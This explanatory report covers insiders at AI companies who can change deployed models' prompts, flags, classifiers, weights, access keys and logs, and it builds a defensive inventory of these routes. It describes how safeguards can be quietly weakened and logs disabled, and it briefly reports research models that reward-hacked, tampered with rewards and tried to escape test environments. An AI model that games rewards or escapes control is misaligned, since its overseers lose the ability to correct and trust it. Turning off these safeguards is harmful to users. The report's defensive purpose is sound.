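# Insiders with deployment permissions as a gap in AI usage policy enforcement

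## How staff can change an AI model that others use

A usage policy sets out what people may and may not use a company's AI models for. Companies enforce it by training models to refuse prohibited requests, filtering traffic, keeping logs and banning offending accounts. Their published descriptions of these safeguards deal mostly with customers. But insiders, meaning employees, contractors and vendor workers with authorised access, sometimes hold a deployment permission, which is the technical ability to change what a running model does or to put a model into use. An insider with the right permission may be able to switch off a safeguard instead of having to get around it.

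A security firm might want Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help it write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in software) for authorised tests, but Claude's filters may block such work. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026, the firm can apply for lighter filtering. The applicant shows a government photo ID and the firm's registration number, supplies proof of the firm's standing, such as a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, and attests that the firm runs background checks and controls its own devices. The firm then waits two weeks or longer. If Anthropic approves, at most 75 people may use the access, and work for the firm's clients needs a second approval. An Anthropic employee who can edit the filter settings may get the same answers as soon as they save the change. Whether a colleague reviews the edit first depends on the company's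 internal procedures, which the usage policy does not cover.

### The path of a request

A customer's question passes through several pieces of software before an answer comes back, and staff can intervene at each one. Companies use much the same pieces but arrange them differently.

A request to the model includes an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account to the developer's servers. (People who use an app log in instead.) Staff issue keys and decide which models each key can access. They can also attach an exemption, which is permission for a person, account or system to use a model without some of the safeguards. Anyone who copies the key also gets the exemption.

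The servers then look up the settings for that account. Many of these are configuration flags, stored settings that turn a behaviour on or off without changing the model. A flag can determine which version of the model answers, whether a filter runs, or whether the model may use a web browser. One flag can control several of these at once, which may not be obvious from its name.

Staff can change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. Because the prompt is ordinary text, changing it requires no training run, and the new wording can govern the next conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safety staff adjusting the system prompts of deployed models after tests flagged harmful output. It also describes adding instructions automatically during a conversation when a user seems to be seeking spam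 or malware. The same channel can be used to remove protective instructions.

A classifier is a separate model that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, or both, and flags or blocks prohibited content. Anthropic makes its own from versions of Claude and runs several at the same time, each to detect one type of harm. Staff choose which traffic a classifier covers and the confidence threshold at which it acts. They can turn it off, which a dashboard would probably show. Raising the threshold is harder to notice because the classifier keeps running but catches less. Some of Anthropic's classifiers also use a written prompt, so anyone who can edit that prompt can change what counts as a violation.

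The request now reaches the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output, including whether it refuses. Staff can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected data, and the resulting model may behave very differently from the original. They can also point the server at a different set of weights. Developers keep some sets that they would never offer to the public, such as those of helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals and are used for research and testing.

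The last setting is logging, which records requests, answers and whatever the classifiers flagged. Switching it off is easy to overlook because users see no change. But later investigations depend on the logs, including any into who changed the other settings.

Of these points, only the weights are "the model" in the narrow sense, and a company that reviews new weights carefully can still leave the others open. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research, counts prompts and retrieval databases as parts of an AI system because they strongly influence what the system can do. Commercial practice supports this broader definition. Anthropic's (2026) system card (a technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the two products as configurations of one new model. Fable 5, the version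 for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Settings and access determine whether those safeguards apply to a customer. From here on, "staff change" therefore covers any prompt, setting, fine-tuned model or access grant that an insider creates.

### From sign-up to ban

Anthropic has published enough for an outsider to trace how it enforces its rules on a customer. The rules are in its *Usage Policy*. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the entry *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including app users, developers, businesses, cloud customers and the end users of products built on Claude. It does not list employees, though "anyone" is broad enough to include them.

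Enforcement starts at login. Anthropic's help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* explains that a person must be in a supported location and have a phone number from one to log in to Claude.ai. Some users must also verify their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects a physical government ID and possibly a live selfie when a user tries to reach certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that the privacy policy allowing these checks on the Free, Pro and Max plans took effect on 8 July 2026 and left out business subscriptions.

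Classifiers run once the customer starts typing. They can block an answer or steer it through the system prompt. Anthropic notes that a block alone does not mean the customer broke a rule. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions temporarily applying more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break rules, and lifting them after a period with few or no violations. Other monitoring covers longer periods. One technique summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns, because an influence campaign may consist of messages that look harmless on their own.

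Anthropic can also act against the account itself. It may warn the customer, slow or limit the service, suspend it or end it, and it does not promise to take these steps in order. For businesses that connect by API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model), warnings depend on thresholds of violation across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The company can also put an entire organisation on hold while a member's own account stays in good standing. Someone who loses an account can appeal, but may not return under a new account or use another person's. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes a similar approach, with automated detection, human review, warnings,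 restrictions and appeals, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

All of these measures act on an account or the messages that pass through it. An engineer who edits a system prompt sends no message and has no customer account to suspend, so these measures don't apply. Other controls may catch the edit. By August 2026, for example, Anthropic had automated review of changes to its infrastructure code. That review is separate from customer enforcement, so a total of 11.4 million bans is not evidence of how well it works.

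Companies also routinely relax safeguards for legitimate reasons. The verification programme alone has three tiers. The usage policy provides for contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their work, and it forbids bypassing guardrails only "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It does not specify who at Anthropic may give that authorisation. An improper exemption will look the same as the many proper ones unless each exemption on record can be traced to a person who had the authority to approve it.

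### Misuse, good intentions and accidents

Insider events fall into three kinds according to what the person meant to do. The kinds call for different defences.

In deliberate misuse, the insider knows the rule and breaks it, perhaps for money, out of conviction or from curiosity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Insiders who do this will usually try to hide it, so controls that rely on their own account of what they did are weak, and the company needs records that they cannot alter.

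Some staff change a model without permission because they mean well. An engineer might notice that the chatbot is giving an embarrassing answer and add a line to the system prompt without asking anyone. xAI attributed one of the 2025 changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok to an employee who thought the edit would help. Employees like this aren't hiding anything, and most would presumably have gone through a review if the software had required one. A compulsory review step should therefore stop a good share of these changes, while background checks on new staff would stop almost none.

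Staff can change a model by accident, by copying a test configuration onto a live server or applying a flag without knowing everything it controls. At Anthropic, for example, an internal-use flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of biological-weapons content on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Accidents can last because no one knows there is anything to report. The way to find them is to routinely compare the live settings with the approved ones.

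The same altered line in the same file could come from a saboteur, a conscientious engineer or an accidental edit, and the effect on users would be identical. Investigators learn the intent later, if at all, so the first response to an unexplained change has to be safe under all three explanations.

### Changing the public's model and using one privately

Who uses the altered model also matters. When staff change a public product, they may affect millions of people, but those people can compare answers and complain. A crude change to a chatbot's prompt may therefore come to light within hours, although a slightly weaker classifier may go unnoticed for longer.

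When staff use a model themselves, no outside users are involved. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before public release or instead of it. Stix and colleagues note that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the external one, and that people inside the company have privileged access to it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a safety test just before release cannot prevent misuse that began months earlier. Both works argue from what could happen. METR gives no count of cases, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little anyone outside the companies knows about internal deployment, so neither work shows how common private misuse is. Even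 so, a review that begins when someone proposes a release will miss an employee who never proposes one.

Some events fit neither description. For example, an employee could exempt a friend's outside account from the model's filters. The public product stays the same and the employee never touches the model, but someone nobody vetted can now use it unfiltered. Any list of staff changes should therefore include access grants.

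### Why staff need some of this freedom

The simplest remedy would be to take these permissions away from everyone, and no developer could work under it.

One reason to reduce a model's safeguards is testing, since a refusal shows very little about whether the model could have helped a criminal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators of cyber capabilities and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards, in part so that they can measure the model's abilities accurately. Helpful-only models serve the same purpose.

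Safeguards also break or misfire, and somebody must be able to correct them. Anthropic, for example, warns that even its approved security customers may still be blocked from permitted work while it tries to reduce false positives. Software companies normally handle corrections through change management, the procedure by which a change is proposed, assessed, approved, tested, released and recorded. For sensitive changes, they may also require two-person approval, which means a change takes effect only after a second authorised person approves it. This is a form of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Emergency access is a recorded way to skip normal approval when waiting would cause harm, for example if a chatbot starts giving out dangerous instructions at three in the morning.

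Safety research requires the most freedom to change a model. Anthropic's researchers suspected that training tasks that let a model earn its reward by cheating were teaching models to behave badly in other situations. To test this, they deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks from real training runs or reviews. In simulations, the model showed a tendency to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several of the company's public models did anything as severe. The finding is useful to anyone who trains models, but to get it, staff had to build a model that no customer could have obtained.

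Once such a model exists, someone has to decide who can run it, and a tool that lets researchers select it may also let their colleagues select it by mistake. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intended.

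## Finding the routes that skip review

If a company has never listed a route to a model, it has probably put no check on that route, and an employee could use it to run a weakly protected model by accident. To find such routes, staff list every way an insider can alter or use a model. For each route, they record who can write to it, who approves changes, what the company tests, what it logs, and who can bypass these controls.

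Some of these questions resemble ones in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior they are, which uses are off limits, what rules bind staff, and whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards. Those questions cover a company's internal models as a group, but an inventory needs an answer for each route, since a company may log every request through its staff chat tool and none through its evaluation system.

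### Building the list

The inventory should include some released models as well as unreleased ones. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does tasks that shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a publicly released model that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The inventory should cover both kinds, because the same public model may run with its filters on in the app and off in a staff tool.

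Starting from the machines is safest. Engineers list every server that answers requests to a model, then trace everything that can change the answer: prompt files, flags, classifier settings, weights, and keys. Someone else uses the permissions system to list every account that can write to any of those things. The two lists will differ, and each difference needs an explanation. The computing bill provides a third check. If a machine ran a model last month but appears on neither list, the company has found a route it did not know about.

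Interviews come after that. They work best with concrete questions, because people often know a shortcut that they would not think to call a deployment route. An interviewer can ask an on-call engineer how they would fix a broken prompt at three in the morning, or ask a researcher where they go when the ordinary model refuses a request.

Each of the five questions has an easy answer that misleads:

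- **Who can write?** The answer is every account with the technical ability, which is usually a longer list than the people whose job it is. It includes vendors, automated accounts and AI agents. A coding agent that runs under an engineer's account has that engineer's permissions. For a route that only lets people use a model, "write" means being able to grant the access or obtain it.
- **Who approves?** The inventory should record whether the software holds the change back until someone approves it, or whether people merely tend to ask. A custom of asking won't stop someone in a hurry.
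- **What does the company test?** What matters is a test of this change, with the settings that users will meet. A safety test of the model from last spring doesn't cover a prompt that someone wrote this morning.
- **What does it log?** A useful log identifies a person, lasts long enough for someone to notice a problem, and sits where the people it records cannot edit it.
- **Who can bypass the rest?** Administrators and on-call engineers usually can. So can whoever runs the approval tool, and people tend to forget them.

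Someone with an ordinary account should then test the answers by making, with permission, a harmless change through each route, such as adding a space to the end of a system prompt, and checking whether anything stops it and whether it appears in the log. Written descriptions of controls can be wrong even at companies that work hard on those controls. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

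The finished inventory is sensitive. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public version could show a malicious insider how to get around them. The same risk is a reason to let only a few people inside the company read the inventory.

### A worked example

Fernhill is an invented company with 300 employees. It sells a chatbot and an API, and pays an outside vendor's contractors to rate its model's answers. Its first inventory lists six routes.

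| Route | Who can write | Who approves | What Fernhill tests | What it logs | Who can bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 40 engineers and 6 support managers, in a web editor | Nobody | Nothing | The latest version and its author | Nobody needs to |
| Configuration flag | 65 engineers, and the coding agents that run under their accounts | A colleague when an engineer creates the flag; nobody when someone changes its value | The flag's default value | Changes of value, for 30 days | On-call engineers, from a command line that keeps no log |
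| Fine-tuned model | 25 researchers | A release board, for public launches | Full safety tests, for public launches | Training runs | Any researcher, by running the model on the research servers |
| Staff access key | 30 managers, who issue keys to their teams | The manager who issues the key | Nothing | Requests, by key | Anyone who borrows a key |
| Evaluation system | 12 evaluators | The head of evaluation | Whether the scores are repeatable | Scores, without the requests behind them | Not known |
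| Contractor platform | 5 Fernhill staff and 3 vendor administrators | The vendor manager, once, when the contract starts | Whether tasks display properly | Contractors' ratings; requests only while a flag is on | Anyone who can change that flag |

Fernhill's system prompt has no bypasses in the last column because it has no controls to bypass, so the column doesn't show that this route is safe. Any of 46 people can rewrite the instructions for every customer, and the editor keeps only the latest version, so an investigator could not recover what the prompt said last Tuesday.

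A reviewer approves the flag when it is created, but nobody has to approve turning it on, which is when users lose the protection. Suppose an engineer creates a flag in March that skips the classifiers during a load test, and a colleague sensibly approves it with the default set to "off". In June, someone can turn it on for live traffic without further approval.

Eight people can change Fernhill's contractor platform directly. Its request logging depends on a flag, so the 65 engineers who can change flags can also turn off that logging. As many as 73 people can therefore alter the platform, along with any agents running under the engineers' accounts. Whoever compiles the inventory has to trace dependencies like this one and copy the engineers' names into the platform's row. Otherwise the row will be misleading, because it will list only the eight people with direct access. Anthropic's internal-use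 flag created the same kind of dependency on its contractor platforms.

Other gaps would matter only after something had gone wrong. Fernhill logs requests by key, so if a contractor borrowed a key, the records would identify the key's owner instead. The evaluation system holds helpful-only models, which need their own controls, but Fernhill keeps the scores and discards the requests. "Not known" should stay in the table until someone has tried to get into that system, because a guess would hide the inventory's most useful finding about it.

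### Why companies miss routes

The gaps at Fernhill had ordinary causes, and staff did not set out to avoid review. Each cause may point to other gaps. There is no public count of how often each cause occurs, so the order below is not a ranking.

**Checks attached to customer accounts.** Filters and violation counts depend on looking up the account behind a request. Staff tools often connect to the model after that lookup, or they share one internal account. Blocking every request without a customer account would break all the internal tools, so engineers tend to let these requests through. Even if the software counts violations on a shared internal account, the usual penalty is a ban, which would cut off the whole team. A company can find such routes by searching its logs for model requests with no customer attached, provided that it logs them.

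**Some systems treat network location or job title as proof of good purpose.** For example, some servers accept any request from the company's own network. That rule made some sense when people had to be inside a locked office to use the network. Now a request from inside the network may come from a contractor working at home, an AI agent, or an intruder with a stolen password. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's current security is probably too weak against sophisticated attackers such as nation-states. An attacker who gets onto the network gains whatever access it provides.

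Access granted by job title becomes a problem more slowly. A company gives everyone in the "researcher" group access to every research model, and people keep that access after they move to other projects. Checking each person's identity on every request fixes part of this, but it doesn't establish whether a researcher has a legitimate reason for the request. The inventory should therefore note whether people ever have to give a reason.

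Many of the most extensive checks, such as outside testing and a published safety report, are triggered by a public launch, which may come long after staff began using the model.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, shows how long staff can have a model before the public does. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it then, and Anthropic did not plan a general release because of the damage attackers could do with it. The public got a successor, Fable 5, in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That was more than three months after staff first had the early version.

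The model was powerful enough for the delay to matter. The institute says it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, for under $50 a run in the cheapest cases. A check tied to the announcement would have come six weeks late, though the dates alone do not show what checks Anthropic made before it gave staff access.

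Internal use before release can last longer than six weeks. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues believe the wait has become shorter since then, and point to three weeks for GPT-5. But that figure covers only the time METR had the model for testing, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The trend could also reverse. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors. Those models might never go through a launch review.

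**Prompts and flags can skip code review.** Software companies usually require a second engineer to read new code before it goes live, and the tools that enforce this cover the repository where the code is stored. Engineers often deliberately move prompts and flags out of the repository so that a colleague can fix a sentence without rebuilding the product. A reviewer approves the code that loads the prompt from a database, and every later edit to the database then reaches users without another review. The move also lets people who don't write code edit the prompt, such as Fernhill's six support managers, who may reasonably think of it as customer-service text.

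**Research tools that later carry real traffic.** A researcher sets up a server for an experiment. It has no filters, because the researcher needs to see what the model does without them, and no logs, because only five people will use it for a week. Then another team notices it is faster than the official server and connects an internal assistant to it. A few months later, a salesperson uses the assistant for a customer trial. Each step changes one address in one file and doesn't feel like a launch, so nobody asks for a launch review. The server may still have "test" in its name, so the inventory should record who has sent it requests in the past month rather than rely on the name to show how it is used.

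**One team may be responsible for both speed and safety.** Suppose the team that runs Fernhill's chatbot is responsible for its response time and also sets the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer. A strict threshold causes delays and wrongful blocks that show up in the team's figures the same week, while a loose one may let through a rare harmful answer that the team never hears about. Honest people in that position will make one small exception after another, each for a good reason. The arrangement can also make the inventory unreliable, because the people who made the exceptions also fill in its rows. Somebody from outside the team should check their entries, preferably by trying the route.

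### What companies say about their internal safeguards

No company has published an inventory like Fernhill's. The closest multi-company source is a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Questions 23 to 25 of the survey's 34 covered internal deployment. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), five of the eight companies it graded replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

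The questions covered only "broad" internal deployment, which the institute defined as many teams having a model for normal use, so they excluded any model that only its developers and testers could reach. OpenAI's answers are clearly labelled, but the attributions to xAI and Z.ai below rely on the order of the columns in the published table.

Question 23 asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered "after" and xAI answered "before". Z.ai chose "partial", meaning that outside tests for cyber-offence, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) had come first.

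Question 24 was about how much safety testing each company required before broad internal use. xAI had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while Z.ai said it made the same effort for internal and external deployment. OpenAI picked none of the options. It wrote that it had no model at or approaching "Critical" capability, the top level in its safety framework, and that such a model would need extra safeguards during development even if it was never released. This answer leaves open what OpenAI required for its existing models.

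Question 25 listed possible safeguards for internal use. xAI ticked filters against misuse and a rule that staff must apply for helpful-only models, show a research need and accept a time limit. Z.ai ticked the same rule and the logging of all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer. Anthropic replied that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" in which each safeguard depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. This reply also appears on Anthropic's own form in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). Google DeepMind answered none of the three questions.

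One of the five companies said that its internal risk management matched its external effort. None selected the option of analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, which is the one most likely to catch a misbehaving insider. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a blank may reflect caution about disclosure as easily as a missing safeguard. The questions also cover less than an inventory would, because they address models and their use but not who can edit a live prompt or change a flag. Fernhill could have given the best available answer to all three questions and still let 46 people rewrite its system prompt without review.

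The institute repeated the questions for its July 2026 edition, which graded nine companies. Five replied again, but Meta joined and xAI dropped out, so the new survey could not show whether xAI had adopted formal requirements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the other companies that did not respond.

OpenAI still answered "after" to the question about outside tests, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use begins. OpenAI's answer on internal requirements was longer than before, and now described an AI monitor that reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and raises an alert when an agent appears to depart from the user's intent or break company security rules. OpenAI said strong cyber capability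 made internal deployment a concern "not because of misuse" but because a model might copy itself out of its systems or sabotage research. A monitor built for that purpose may catch an employee who uses an agent to break a security rule, but it might miss one who edits a prompt by hand.

Z.ai now said that its internal requirements were formal but less strict than its external ones, whereas eight months earlier it had claimed they were equally strict. But it selected more safeguards than before, adding misuse filters, analysis of all internal use, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs. It no longer selected the rule on helpful-only models.

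Anthropic repeated that its safeguards varied by product and use. The institute also found that Anthropic promises in its safety policy to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This promise is tied to AI that can automate research in key fields. Anthropic lists stricter measures in the policy only as recommendations for the industry as a whole. These include limiting staff access to the parts of a company's work they need, restrictions to prevent unauthorised changes to models, and enforcing the usage policy against all employees, including the chief executive.

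## Estimating the risk from insiders

Fernhill, the invented company in the inventory example, has 46 people who can rewrite its system prompt. The inventory doesn't show how likely any of them is to misuse that ability, and nobody has published a reliable rate for AI companies. Researchers have studied insiders in other industries for more than twenty years. They can describe fairly well how insiders who misuse their access behave, but know much less about how common such insiders are.

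### What caught insiders have in common

CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has one of the largest collections of cases, with more than 3,000 insider incidents gathered since 2001. The seventh edition of its handbook, the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), divides incidents into theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, misuse of authorised access, espionage, workplace violence and unintentional harm. Most of these have a counterpart at an AI company. For example, copying model weights is theft, weakening a classifier to cause harm is sabotage, and selling exemptions would be fraud.

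Sabotage is the closest match to a malicious change made by staff. The most common method in the CERT cases was altering critical data, with 135 incidents, while inserting malicious code accounted for 42. Rewriting a live prompt is closer to altering data, since it takes a password and a text editor but no special skill.

The most detailed picture of saboteurs comes from an old study, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service. The researchers examined 49 cases of sabotage at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. They used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea. Their percentages leave out cases where the relevant fact was missing.

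About 90% of these insiders had received administrator or other privileged access on joining, and 86% held technical jobs. By the time of the attack, only 43% still had authorised access. Another 31% had found a way back in after their employers cut them off, and the remaining 26% were no longer authorised but had never been cut off. In the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65% of the employers had not changed them when someone left. Fernhill issues access keys to whole teams, so it could easily make the same mistake.

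Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. An event or series of events triggered 92% of the attacks, most often a dismissal, a dispute with the employer, or a demotion or transfer. The larger CERT collection shows a similar pattern. Its most frequent sources of stress are termination (375 incidents) and resignation (245), compared with 55 incidents for a change of position within the organisation. Gardner and colleagues note that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, and advise security staff to review at least the previous 90 days of activity when someone resigns.

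Warning signs are harder to use. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had already attracted attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work. But the study had no comparison group of employees who behaved the same way and never damaged anything, and such employees are probably common. A more useful finding is that in 31% of cases someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. A confidential way to report a colleague might have stopped some of those attacks.

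Insider attacks are hard to predict from a person's background. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* finds no demographic profile of a malicious insider. Only 30% of the saboteurs in its cases had ever been arrested, so a check for past arrests would have passed the other 70%.

Most of the attacks were discovered because something visibly went wrong. An irregularity in the data or the system exposed 63% of them and a system failure exposed 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security team, including customers, noticed 71%. Logs then helped to identify the culprit in 70% of cases, even though three-quarters of the insiders had tried to hide their identity or actions. An AI company can't count on visible failures or customer reports to reveal that an insider has raised a classifier's threshold, because the change doesn't crash anything and the customers who benefit are unlikely to complain.

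### The cases that nobody counts

Both sets of findings come from insiders who were caught. CERT's collection contains only incidents in which a court convicted the person or found them liable. Keeney and colleagues drew on news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warn that their cases may not be representative. Someone had notified law enforcement in 96% of their cases. Many employers never report incidents, because the damage is too small, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity.

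This probably skews the picture towards angry people who break things. An employee who quietly reads other people's records, or one the company dismisses discreetly, may never appear in it. A well-meant prompt edit would rarely reach a court.

Surveys suggest that CERT's collection leaves out many incidents. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 60% of organisations reported at least twenty insider incidents a year. At that frequency, 250 organisations would have about as many incidents in one year as CERT collected in twenty, though the survey presumably counted many smaller events. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders over 18 months, and about a fifth of those had more than 20 incidents. The two surveys count different things, and neither divides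 incidents by the number of people who had access, which is necessary to calculate a rate.

The organisations in the CERT data also differ from AI developers. Nearly half of the victims are in finance and public administration, and 6.5% are in information technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider guide in September 2026 for the first time in six years, but according to SecureWorld, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees. It does not cover employees who alter an AI model.

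### Three cases and the controls that were missing

On 2 November 2017, President Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer-support employee had done it on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017). Bahtiyar Duysak, who later came forward, was a contractor in the team that handled reports of abuse. WHYY's *Man who deactivated Trump’s Twitter account* (2017) recounts that Duysak received a report about the account, started the deactivation and left the building. Duysak called it a mistake, had not expected the deactivation to go through, and denied breaking any rules.

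Two-person approval for prominent accounts would have prevented the deactivation, whether it was a protest or a slip. Removing Duysak's access a day earlier would have worked too, but only if Twitter had also stopped assigning him reports while he was still on shift. A background check would almost certainly have found nothing. Engadget (2017) reported that Twitter said it had since added safeguards against a repeat. The company was lucky that millions of people could see that the account was gone.

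A payroll employee at a telecommunications firm moved to a job that no longer required privileged access to payroll accounts, but the firm didn't remove her access. She gave an associate, who said he was starting a financial services business, confidential information on 1,500 of the firm's employees, including credit card and social security numbers. He used it to commit more than 100 identity thefts, which caused over $1 million in damage.

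The best control in this case would have been a review of permissions whenever someone changes jobs. Separation of duties over changes would not have stopped her, because she made no changes. An alert for unusually high numbers of record views might have caught her partway through, depending on how fast she worked. The victims were colleagues, but the same oversight in a database of chatbot conversations would expose customers.

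Gardner and colleagues describe a systems administrator at a company that managed prescription benefits. Fearing a layoff, she planted a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when a set condition is met. She kept her job but left the bomb in place, and when it failed to go off on the intended day, she fixed the error. It would have wiped data on more than 70 servers, including a database that warned of dangerous drug interactions. A colleague found it 14 months after she created it, while investigating a system fault. She was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

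A mandatory second reviewer would have had two chances to spot the code, when the insider planted it and when she repaired it. Revoking departing employees' access would not have helped, because she never left. Comparing the live system with its approved version, a check used to catch accidental changes, would probably have found the bomb much sooner than a chance fault did.

No single control would have prevented all three incidents. A company that spends its whole budget for controls on approvals is still exposed to insiders who read information without changing anything.

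### Means, motive and opportunity

Investigators traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity to commit a crime. Delaney and colleagues apply the same test to insiders at AI companies. Means are the skills and tools to cause harm and hide it. Motive is the inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is the chance to act undetected, given the company's access controls and monitoring. A company can support a claim that the risk is low by showing that insiders lack one of these, but Delaney and colleagues advise giving evidence on all three in case one argument fails.

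A capable model probably adds most to an insider's means. The prescription company's administrator needed to be a programmer, but an employee with the same grudge and no such skill might now ask an AI agent to write the code and disguise it. A model that refuses offers some protection, though a helpful-only model generally won't refuse. Delaney and colleagues suggest testing whether internal models refuse clearly harmful requests, even from authorised staff. They also suggest measuring how much more help an internal model gives than a public one, because an insider who gains nothing from the internal model could do as much harm with the public one. They expect arguments that rest on insiders' lack of means to weaken as models improve.

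The model also changes what an insider stands to gain. Delaney and colleagues describe internal models as valuable targets for theft and sabotage, and warn that insiders may work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. An employee with no complaint against the company could therefore act for money or under threat. Managers who have learned from the CERT cases to watch for disgruntled staff might overlook that person. Vetting helps, but Delaney and colleagues think even world-class personnel security would miss some foreign agents.

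Insiders have more opportunity to misuse AI agents when companies give those agents more access. An agent that automates research may need access to the company's code and training systems, and whoever directs the agent can use that access. A harmful change also becomes easier to hide if agents make thousands of changes a day, because reviewers have less time for each one.

The test fits deliberate misuse better than mistakes. Someone who applies the wrong flag by mistake has no motive, so a company cannot rule out accidents by pointing to the good character of its staff. Delaney and colleagues were also thinking of catastrophes such as bioweapons. Under their proposal, updating a system prompt would not by itself trigger a new risk report. That is reasonable for a regulator with limited time, but a company enforcing its usage policy also has to worry about the prompt, which nearly every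 permission holder has the means to change. The company can usually do most about opportunity, because it can shorten the list of permission holders far more easily than it can learn their motives.

### Which insiders developers say they can stop

Developers have published little about the risk from insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This passage sets a goal but doesn't show how close OpenAI has come to meeting it.

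Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the protections on its most capable models at the time as meeting AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include live classifiers, manual vetting of users exempted from those classifiers, and controls to prevent theft of model weights. But the company stated that "sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of ASL-3, because defending against them would take more security investment than it had achieved. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an insider working with a nation's intelligence service.

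The statement appears in an appendix on the security of model weights, so it is mainly about theft. It still means that a customer or regulator should not read "ASL-3" as a promise of protection against every employee. It doesn't show that Anthropic could stop a less sophisticated insider, or that its controls on prompts and flags have the same limits as its controls on weights.

Delaney and colleagues still cited this position at the end of April 2026. Anthropic planned to publish a new risk report every three to six months, so anyone relying on the February statement should check it against the latest edition. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was still building protection against employees accidentally running weakly protected agents, which gives no reason to assume that the gap has closed. But this protection addresses a different problem from weight theft, so its incomplete state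 is only weak evidence about sophisticated insiders.

### An illustrative estimate

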